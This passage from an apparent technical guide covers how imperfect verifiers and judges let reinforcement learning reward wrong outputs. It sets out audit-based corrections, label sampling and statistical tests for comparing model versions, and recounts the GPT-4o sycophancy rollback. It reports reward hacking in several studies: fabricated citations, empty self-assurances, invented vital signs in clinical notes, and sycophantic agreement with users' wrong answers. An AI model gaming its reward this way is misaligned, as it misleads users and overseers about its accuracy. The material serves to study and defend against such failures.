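The average reward equals the probability p that the verifier accepts an output. If q is the share of accepted outputs that are errors, then:

probability of a correct output = p × (1 − q)

Suppose training raises p from 70% to 80% but also raises q from 30% to 45%. Correct outputs fall from 49% to 44%, even though the average reward has gone up by 10 points. Over a short stretch of training, correctness falls exactly when:

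p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

The left side is the correctness lost because errors make up more of the accepted outputs. The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs overall.

Training can make accepted errors more common relative to correct outputs, even though both earn the same reward. It reinforces the outputs that the model writes, so common outputs get more reinforcement than rare ones. In the simplest case, with one possible output of each kind, the share of errors grows whenever accepted errors are more common than correct outputs.

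In a real model, reinforcing one output also changes the probability of similar ones. Suppose correct answers cite more sources than rejected answers do, and fabricated answers cite the most of all. Training then pushes the model towards citing more sources, which favours the fabricated answers.

Moya and colleagues simulated this with the verifier initially accepting two thirds of outputs. When errors made up 10% of the accepted outputs at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. An early gain in accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that further training will help.

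Errors that weak tests accept do not always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small code model on 250 programming tasks using the roughly three tests supplied with each, and trained a matching model using about 100 extra tests per task instead. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet accuracy on new tasks ended only 0.2 points lower than with the extra tests, and the rate of accepted errors stayed flat for 400 steps. The model seems to have kept making the same mistakes as before, without learning to exploit the tests. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

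*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a less reassuring result on medical and science questions. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, its scores diverged from those of a stronger panel of judges, and the trained model's performance peaked at step 200. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for GPT-4o-mini, the two scores stayed close and the model kept improving until the final checkpoint. The panel could also be wrong, so this comparison does not measure correctness.

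### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect accepted errors using only the data that training already produces. Their training record includes every prompt, output and verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients at each step. It contains no information about correctness apart from the verdicts.

Suppose a prompt asks for a country where a certain bird breeds, and the verifier accepts any European country. The model sometimes answers Norway and sometimes Sweden. Compare a world where the bird breeds in both countries with a world where it breeds only in Norway, so that "Sweden" is an accepted error. The same training would run as follows in both worlds:

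1. Training starts from the same model.
2. With the same random choices, it picks the same prompt and the model writes the same answer.
3. The verifier gives the same verdict, because its verdict depends on the answer and not on the bird.
4. The verdict leads to the same update, so the models are still identical at the next step.

The two records therefore match at every step, however long training lasts, so a monitor that reads only the record gives the same output in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the world where the bird breeds in both countries, and if it raises no alarm, it misses the error in the world where the bird breeds only in Norway. Randomizing the monitor does not help, because its chance of raising an alarm is still the same in both worlds.

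Someone can know that some accepted answers are wrong and still not know which ones. If the bird breeds only in Sweden, the record is the same as before, but "Norway" is now the error. Any guess about which answer is wrong will be correct in only one of these two cases.

This also means that no correction is guaranteed to work. An update that makes "Sweden" less probable removes errors if the bird breeds only in Norway, but removes correct answers if it breeds only in Sweden. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model has the same weakness, because it limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. If training has made the model more accurate than the original, pulling it back towards the original makes it less accurate.

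The proof rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still succeed in a particular case. For example, a monitor with information about birds that the record lacks might recognise the error. An audit label supplies such information directly. Once an ornithologist marks "Sweden" as wrong, the only possible world left is the one where the bird breeds only in Norway.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, adds audits to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each round has six steps:

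1. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, and the verifier accepts or rejects them.
2. The developer picks some accepted outputs at random, for example a quarter, and an expert marks each one correct or wrong.
3. From the errors found, the developer estimates h, the change to the model's parameters that would raise the probability of accepted errors fastest. With a quarter of outputs audited, each error counts four times, to stand for the errors that nobody checked.
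4. From all the verdicts, the developer estimates g, the change that would raise acceptance fastest.
5. The developer removes the part of h that points along g, which leaves v = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g.
6. The developer takes the ordinary training step and then moves the parameters in the direction opposite to v.

Step 5 is the projection. In a model with two parameters, if g = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), then v = (0, 2). Moving against h would also reduce acceptance, and some of that loss might come from correct outputs. Moving against v leaves acceptance unchanged for a small step. Since every accepted output is either correct or an accepted error, any probability that the errors lose goes to correct outputs.

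The correction works if it is stronger than the reward's push towards errors. Moya and colleagues also bound the share of errors among accepted outputs after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ q(0) × e^(−at) + (D / 4a) × (1 − e^(−at))

Here a is the strength of the correction and D is the largest push towards errors during training. If q starts at 50%, with a = 1 and D = 0.4, the limit falls over time from 50% towards 10%. Doubling a would halve the final limit to 5%.

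These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The audits must cover every accepted error. Random audits do this on average if every accepted output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, but a low chance makes the estimates noisy. At 1%, each error found counts 100 times. If the experts never check some type of output, the method may not reduce errors in that type of output. The labels must also be correct, and the verifier and the mix of prompts must stay the same.

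The method also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output. Real verifiers often do, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, measures these false negatives separately from accepted errors, which it calls false positives. The monitor still fails when false negatives are allowed, because all the worlds in the proof remain possible. False negatives also weaken the correction's guarantee. Suppose a correction holds acceptance at 70% and cuts accepted errors from 20% of outputs to 10%, so that accepted correct outputs rise from 50% to 60%. If rejected correct outputs fall from 25% to 10% at the same time, total accuracy drops from 75% to 70%.

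This assumption rarely holds for user approval, since users may reject a correct answer that contradicts them. Audits might still improve an update based on thumbs-up clicks, but the guarantee does not cover that case. The developer would also need to audit some of the disliked answers.

### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a task where the correct answer is always known. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and a sequence of six digits to convert. For instance, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112212 becomes 121221211221. The verifier checks only the last two of the 12 digits. Every prompt also includes a hint that ends in the right two digits but contains an earlier mistake, so a model that copies the hint gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

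They first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on examples of all three kinds of output. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 outputs per round. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each kind of training.

| | Correct | Accepted errors | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
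| Projected correction, all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

Ordinary training and the corrected versions look equally successful when judged by reward alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs instead of all of them reduced the average number of labels per run from 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

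The projection made little difference to final accuracy, so most of the benefit came from the labels, and a developer could reasonably start with the simpler correction. The projection did help earlier in training. When every accepted output was audited, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The task suits auditing unusually well because accepted errors made up 39% of outputs at the start, so random audits found many of them, and because copying the hint is the same mistake on every prompt. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, errors remained common when audits covered only a small, fixed part of the possible outputs. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method would work at the much lower audit rates feasible in a large training run.

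A study of school arithmetic suggests that lower rates can sometimes be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to add empty assurances that its answer must be right.

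Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse. But when the judge had the true answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. A few true answers may have helped this much because the same empty assurances work on every problem, so penalising them on some prompts discourages them on all. If an error occurs in only one subject, the developer probably needs labels from that subject.

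### Why ordinary samples miss rare errors

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs a developer should label. In their setting, the developer uses a small number of expert labels to correct a language-model judge, then trains the model against the corrected judge. Developers often label a random sample of the current model's outputs, which can work when the judge's mistakes are common there. In Zhang's experiment, for example, 16 programs per task from the untrained model were enough to predict fairly well where accepted errors would occur.

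Random sampling fails when the judge overrates something the model rarely writes. Suppose a wrong answer appears 1% of the time, and the judge scores it 1.5 points above the right answer. A sample of 50 outputs has about a 40% chance of including it. If it doesn't appear, the developer won't discover the judge's error.

Training would then raise the wrong answer from 1% of outputs to 80%. In the formula given earlier, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward), so when β = 4, the wrong answer's odds rise by a factor of e^6, or about 403.

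Dandapanthula and colleagues prove how large this disadvantage can be in a simplified case. The model has one good output and K equally rare bad ones, and each label corrects the judge on only one output. The best possible sampling needs roughly K log K labels to find the bad outputs. Random sampling from the current model needs about 1/ε times as many, where ε is the total probability of the bad outputs. If bad outputs appear 1% of the time, that is about 100 times as many.

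### Envelope sampling

Their solution, envelope sampling, starts from a bound on regret. Regret measures how much worse the trained model is than one trained directly on the experts' own scores, after allowing for the usual penalty for drifting. They show that:

regret ≤ (β / 2) × coverage factor × remaining judge error

The remaining judge error is the variance of the difference between the experts' scores and the corrected judge's scores on the kind of outputs the developer labels. It is a variance because adding the same amount to every score would not change what the model learns.

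The coverage factor is the highest probability an output could reach after training divided by its probability of being selected for labelling, for whichever output makes this ratio largest. In the example above, the wrong answer has a 1% chance of being selected and could reach 80% after training, so its ratio is 80. If the developer instead selected the right and wrong answers equally often, no ratio could be higher than 2.

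The developer doesn't know in advance which outputs training will favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every set of scores within a chosen distance of the judge's. For each output, they find the highest probability that training on any of these scores could give it. These highest probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, form the envelope, which the developer uses to set how often to label each output. No other way of choosing outputs has a lower worst-case coverage factor. The result assumes that the experts' scores lie within the chosen distance, which the developer usually can't verify.

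In practice, the developer can draw such a sample without listing every possible output:

1. Train a trial copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample outputs from the trial copy and keep each one with a certain probability, which is higher for outputs that the copy rarely writes.
3. Have experts label the outputs that remain.
4. Correct the judge using these labels.
5. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

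The trial copy makes errors that the judge scores too highly, and makes them often enough to find. Favouring the copy's rarer outputs also helps with errors that it seldom makes, and with good outputs that it has nearly stopped producing because the judge scores them too low.

### The sycophancy test

In the first experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It had to choose between the correct answer and the user's. The judge was the same model with instructions to reward agreement with the user.

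Before training, the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Training against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. The table shows how much the labels reduced the error rate.

| Labels drawn | Wrong answers, sampling the current model | Wrong answers, envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| 64 | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 256 | 33.5% | 2.1% |

Sampling from the current model produced the correct answer 97% of the time, so it rarely produced the answers that the judge overrated. Envelope sampling produced the wrong answer about half the time.

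An expert would need to provide fewer labels than the number drawn, because both methods often drew an answer that already had a label. There were 58 questions with two possible answers each, so an expert could have labelled all 116 answers. Labelling 58 distinct answers reduced the error to 36.9% with ordinary sampling and 19.4% with envelope sampling.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also used the formula to calculate the effect of training instead of training a model, and each label corrected the judge on only one answer. This isolates the effect of choosing different outputs, but it doesn't show how many labels a developer would need for open-ended conversation, where one label might correct many similar answers.

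### The clinical-note experiment

The second experiment did train models. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and Qwen3-8B judged how completely each note covered nine elements, including vital signs. This judge rewarded invented measurements. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures.

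For each method, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of physicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions to fix the disagreements. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the note-writing model against each corrected judge and tested it on 16 other appointments. The table shows results after 128 updates, averaged over three runs.

| | Before training | Labels from the current model | Labels from the envelope |
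|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The original judge gave its highest score to the notes with the most fabrications. Envelope sampling prevented this damage, but quality was hardly better than before training.

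Both sets of corrected instructions warned against invented measurements. Those written from envelope samples gave the vital signs section a score of zero if it contained any invented number, while the others only limited or reduced the score. This difference had no visible effect after 32 updates, when 0.5% of notes had three or more invented vital signs under either judge, so a short trial run might have missed the problem.

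The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 40.6 percentage points for the difference between the methods. Of the 38 notes with three or more invented vital signs in the ordinary-sampling group, 26 came from one of the three runs. One earlier run with older models and 1,600 notes per method showed the same pattern, with rates of 17.4% and 0.2%.

A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 Terra both labelled the eight notes used for correction and scored the final notes. Claude Opus 4.8 did both in the older-model run. Neither experiment shows that physicians would find the corrected notes more accurate.

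Labelling the trial copy's outputs directly, with no preference for rare ones, did about as well as envelope sampling in both tasks. In the clinical task, after 64 updates, ordinary sampling left 29 of 192 notes with three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 1 for this simpler method. In the sycophancy task, the simpler method reduced the error to 4.8% after 256 labels.

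Envelope sampling had a large advantage only in a simulation where the judge overrated four errors by different amounts. There, the trial copy mostly made the error the judge overrated most, so its ordinary outputs seldom revealed the other three. A developer could reasonably begin with the simpler method and add envelope sampling if the judge seems to have several faults.

### Reserving a separate set of labels

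Labels used to correct training are no longer held out, even if the model never sees them and they only change the judge's instructions. A judge corrected to stop rewarding invented vital signs might still reward invented allergies, and rechecking the same eight notes would not reveal this.

These labels are also a poor measure of accuracy because the developer chose them to find errors. In the sycophancy task, about half of the envelope sample was wrong, but the model was wrong only 3.1% of the time. Audits of accepted outputs have a similar problem because they leave out everything the verifier rejected.

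The developer therefore needs a separate set of prompts, reserved before the correction begins. Experts, ideally not those who supplied the correction labels, should label a random sample of the finished model's answers to these prompts.

A reserved set of factual questions gives stronger evidence if it differs from the training data in subject or format, as well as in the prompts themselves. Moya and colleagues used 608 digit tasks for training, 208 for tracking progress and 208 for the final test, with no task in more than one set. But the same replacement rules appeared in all three sets, so the test shows only that the model could apply familiar rules to new sequences.

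The reserved set will often need more labels than the correction. In the experiments, 72 labels in one case and eight in another were enough to change a model's behaviour substantially, but a few dozen labels can't reliably detect a drop in accuracy of a few points. A developer who uses every label for correction can't confirm that it worked, because the remaining errors don't show up in the training record.

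## Measuring a change in accuracy between two model versions

The gap between 680 and 640 correct answers in the running example could come from a real loss of accuracy, from chance or from the grader's mistakes. We first assume that the grader is always right and that nobody chose the new checkpoint for its score on these questions, since choosing it that way would inflate the score.

### Comparing answers question by question

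Both versions answered the same 1,000 questions, so the developer can sort the questions by which version got them right:

| | New checkpoint right | New checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 590 | 90 |
| Current model wrong | 50 | 270 |

The versions differ on 140 questions, and the current model is right on 90 of them. If the two were equally accurate, each would have an even chance of being right on any of these questions. A fair coin gives 90 or more heads in 140 tosses only about once in 2,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the current model's lead.

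This is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends for detecting that a model has got worse. The original 1947 test uses the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. Here it is 40² / 140 = 11.4, well above the usual cut-off of 3.84.

The test doesn't give the size of the fall. For that, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated tests:

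fall = (b − c) / N = (90 − 50) / 1,000 = 4 points

standard error = √[((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²) / N] = √[(0.14 − 0.0016) / 1,000] = 1.18 points

95% interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 1.18 = 1.7 to 6.3 points

If the developer treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the interval would run from −0.1 to 8.1, which includes zero. Kübler and colleagues estimate that this mistake typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for compressed models. Using the paired test on several large benchmarks, they could confirm a fall as small as 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B.

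### Repeated and related questions

Some of a model's answers change between runs even without an update. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a second, but its verdict changed on 7 items.

Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this noise. In an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Miller advises against making the model's output less random just to steady the score, since this also changes the behaviour under test.

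Repeats and paraphrases do not count as extra questions. If the 1,000 questions were 250 facts in four wordings each, and a model always got all four wordings right or all four wrong, the test would be only as informative as 250 questions, and the interval would be twice as wide, at about −0.6 to 8.6 points. On DROP, a set of 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. The simplest remedy is to estimate the interval by resampling whole groups of related questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases.

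### Setting the largest acceptable fall

A significance test can mislead a developer who wants to show that an update did no harm. With few enough questions, almost any fall is statistically insignificant. A non-inferiority test avoids this by starting from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, which the data then have to disprove. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the rule in a form that suits a release gate:

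1. Before testing, the developer chooses a margin, the largest fall in accuracy that would be tolerable.
2. The developer tests both versions and calculates the 95% interval for the fall.
3. The checkpoint passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

The table applies a 2-point margin to three possible results, assuming that the versions disagree on about 14% of questions.

| Questions | Measured fall | 95% interval | Significant fall? | Passes? |
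|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1.7 to 6.3 | Yes | No |
| 250 | 1 point | −3.6 to 5.6 | No | No |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The second checkpoint fails because 250 questions are too few to rule out a large loss. The third is almost certainly less accurate than the current model, but by an amount the developer had already decided to accept.

Medical researchers use the same rule to test whether a gentler treatment works nearly as well as a standard one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial set a margin of 8 points, and its 90% interval ran from −3.8 to 3.9, so the treatment passed.

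Developers seem to set margins much less often. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Without a margin set in advance, a developer can look at the result first and then call a drop of any size negligible.

The margin should reflect the harm from extra errors. If users ask a million factual questions a day, a 2-point drop in accuracy leaves 20,000 more of them without a correct answer. Small losses can also add up. With a 2-point margin and enough test questions, five successive updates could each lose 1.9 points and still pass, leaving the model 9.5 points less accurate. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version.

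### How many questions a margin requires

If the two versions are equally accurate, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about:

N = (z + 0.84)² × d / margin²

Here d is the share of questions on which one version is right and the other wrong, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval or 1.64 for a 90% interval. Singh calculated the 90% figures for margins of 1 to 3 points using a disagreement of 14%, which was typical between compressed and original models on MMLU and is the same as in the running example.

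| Margin | Questions, 90% interval | Questions, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,656 | about 11,000 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | about 2,750 |
| 3 points | 962 | about 1,220 |
| 5 points | about 350 | about 440 |

Singh presents the figures as the sample sizes needed to show that a model is neither better nor worse, but the formula gives an 80% chance of success only for the one-sided test of whether it is worse, which is the test a release gate requires.

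Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. The 1,000 questions in the running example can support a margin of about 3.3 points, so a 2-point margin needs a larger test. The test must be larger still if accuracy has really fallen, even by a tolerable amount. If the true fall is 1 point and the margin is 2, only 1 point separates them, so the test needs as many questions as it would for a 1-point margin with no true fall.

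The number of questions needed depends more on the disagreement rate than on how difficult the questions are. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compressed models typically disagreed with the originals on only 4.8% of questions, so a 2-point margin required 749 questions instead of 2,164. An update that retrains a model's style may change more answers than compression does, so the developer should first measure the disagreement rate on a trial set.

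### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Now suppose that a language model did the marking. It accepts a share a of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is θ, the measured accuracy is aθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (a − f)

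*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model graders. Experts mark a sample of answers to estimate a, the share of correct answers the grader accepts, and f, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a measured accuracy of 64% gives a corrected accuracy of (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 63.5%. If the new checkpoint's errors are more fluent and the grader accepts 20% of them, the same measured accuracy gives (0.64 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 58.7%.

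| Correction | Current model | New checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 64.0% | 4.0 points |
| Grader accepts 10% of both versions' wrong answers | 68.2% | 63.5% | 4.7 points |
| Grader accepts 10% of the current model's wrong answers and 20% of the new checkpoint's | 68.2% | 58.7% | 9.6 points |

If the last row is the true one, reusing the current model's error rates would understate the loss by half. It can also enlarge a false gain. Suppose the grader had accepted 70% of the new checkpoint's answers, an apparent gain of 2 points. Adjusting with the old error rates would give a gain of 2.4 points, but adjusting with the correct rates would give a loss of 1.6.

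Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as a and f stay the same. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested that condition on 35 versions of a coding agent that fixes software bugs. Language models judged each fix, and Li compared their verdicts with the code's test results. The judges accepted failed fixes more often when the fixes came from more capable agents.

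Across 20 pairs of versions, correcting with the judge's error rates on the older version raised the average error in the measured change from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The 19.5-point figure is very imprecise. In about a quarter of Li's resampled datasets, the correction was undefined for at least one pair because the judge accepted wrong fixes at least as often as right ones. These were coding tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for factual answers.

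Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that sharing one correction between two models could reverse their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader's uncorrected marks put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead. The grader could barely distinguish right from wrong in Gemma's answers (a − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's). The formula divides by a − f, so a small value magnifies every mistake.

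The developer therefore has to measure the grader's errors again on each checkpoint's answers. Regrading a fixed set of old answers can show whether the grader has changed, but not whether it is more likely to mark the new checkpoint's wrong answers as correct.

The correction also widens the interval. If experts have marked n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers, and the grader has marked N answers with a measured accuracy of m, the variance is approximately:

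[m(1 − m)/N + θ² × a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (a − f)²

For the new checkpoint, with f at 10% and 100 expert labels of each kind, this gives 63.5%, plus or minus 5.4 points. With a perfect grader, the margin would be plus or minus 3.0 points.

With very few labels, the formula can return impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an estimate that relied on three labels of one kind produced error rates below zero. The correction also can't recover missed errors when the grader never reports any. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer-service conversations in which the grader flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 faults.

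### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine grades with a few expert labels without estimating a and f separately:

estimated accuracy = grader's score on all answers − average of (grader's mark − expert's mark) on labelled answers

Suppose the grader marks 10,000 of the new checkpoint's answers and accepts 64%. Experts and the grader both mark another 200 answers, chosen at random. The experts accept 120 (60%) and the grader accepts 130 (65%). The grader's acceptance rate is 5 points too high on this sample, so the checkpoint's estimated accuracy is 64 − 5 = 59%.

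Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The grader's average excess appears in both terms, so it cancels out. A bad grader widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. The estimate is unbiased only if the labelled answers are a random sample from the same checkpoint, so a developer can't simply reuse labels collected to find errors.

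A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader receives:

estimated accuracy = experts' score + λ × (grader's score on all answers − grader's score on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. In the example, the estimate is most precise when λ is about 0.78. The table compares the methods, assuming the grader accepted 16 of the 80 wrong answers in the labelled sample and rejected 6 of the 120 correct ones.

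| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 64.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Experts alone | 60.0% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 58.7% | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 59.0% | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | 59.2% | ±4.4 points |

The estimate from the grader alone looks the most precise but is about 5 points too high. Prediction-powered inference is as precise here as using about 430 expert labels without a grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen method in large samples. The Rogan-Gladen method has the advantage that it can use labels from a sample with a different share of correct answers.

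Researchers are extending prediction-powered inference to more kinds of evaluation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to scores that combine many smaller judgements, and tests it on a public benchmark and on an A/B test in a working product. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets people use earlier results to choose which models to compare next, which the basic formula does not allow.

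Much of this work estimates preferences. For instance, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to help predict human votes between chatbots. GPT-5.2 agreed with those votes 68% of the time. The method estimates whatever the human labels measure, so correcting a grader with users' votes would give an unbiased estimate of approval, not accuracy.

The savings can also be much smaller when comparing two versions. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that adding a judge's marks narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%. Two versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves little difference for the judge to predict. Li still recommends having people mark both versions' current outputs rather than relying on a judge alone. For short factual questions, experts can skip any question to which both versions gave the same answer, since it can't affect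 the difference.

### Damage that averages hide

Average accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Among 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, Singh found 145 with identical scores, and in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, about 17% of answers went from right to wrong and as many went from wrong to right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates could raise average accuracy while making some answers worse. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse.

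Results by domain can show where the losses are. Suppose the running example's 1,000 questions divide as follows. The p-value is the probability that a split would be at least this uneven if the two versions were equally accurate.

| Domain | Questions | Current model right | New checkpoint right | Only current right | Only new right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 200 | 140 | 110 | 38 | 8 | below 0.0001 |
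| Law | 200 | 130 | 124 | 16 | 10 | 0.33 |
| History | 300 | 210 | 208 | 18 | 16 | 0.86 |
| Science | 300 | 200 | 198 | 18 | 16 | 0.86 |

Overall accuracy fell by 4 points, and three quarters of that loss is in medicine, where accuracy fell by 15 points. The overall figure would greatly understate the harm to people with medical questions.

Abstentions also need a separate count, whichever abstention score the developer uses. Suppose the current model's other 320 responses were 120 wrong answers and 200 abstentions. The new checkpoint's other 360 might be 260 wrong answers and 100 abstentions, or 80 wrong answers and 280 abstentions. Correct answers fall by 4 points in both cases, but wrong answers more than double in the first and drop by a third in the second.

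A comparison of results with and without a stated mistaken belief also needs an interval. In the earlier example, stating a mistaken belief reduced the new checkpoint's accuracy by 7 points more than the current model's. To test this difference, the developer calculates each version's drop in accuracy on every question, subtracts the current model's drop from the new checkpoint's, and finds the interval for the average. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval is 3.9 to 10.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

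### Allowing for multiple comparisons

The more subgroups a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look worse by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Holm method limits this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. In the domain table, the medical result easily passes the first threshold of 0.0125. The law result misses the second, 0.0167, so the method stops there.

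This correction can change conclusions considerably. In a public comparison of several models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. Choosing the subgroups before seeing any results also helps. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applies the Holm method to all 40 tests and separately to the 28 planned in advance.

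If a release gate requires a checkpoint to pass a non-inferiority test in every subgroup, adding subgroups makes a good model more likely to fail. For example, an unchanged model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has an 11% chance of passing all ten. The developer doesn't need the Holm correction for this gate, because extra subgroups don't make it easier for a worse model to pass.

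Small subgroups need wider margins. With 200 questions and 14% disagreement, even an 80% chance of passing requires a margin of about 7.4 points. A developer who wants a strict margin for medicine therefore needs many more medical questions. Developers should reserve strict margins for the few subgroups where errors would do the most harm.

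## Deciding whether to release: GPT-4o and Cursor Composer compared

Two companies have described how they decide whether to release models trained on users' reactions. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the users who tried it liked it, and withdrew it within days. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' behaviour and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

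### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined several candidate changes to GPT-4o into one model after each had looked beneficial alone. The changes included making better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The combined model generally did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release tests did not include one for it.

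The company therefore had to weigh good figures against a few testers' impressions. It went with the figures and later called this the wrong decision. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, and finished it on Friday.
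- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

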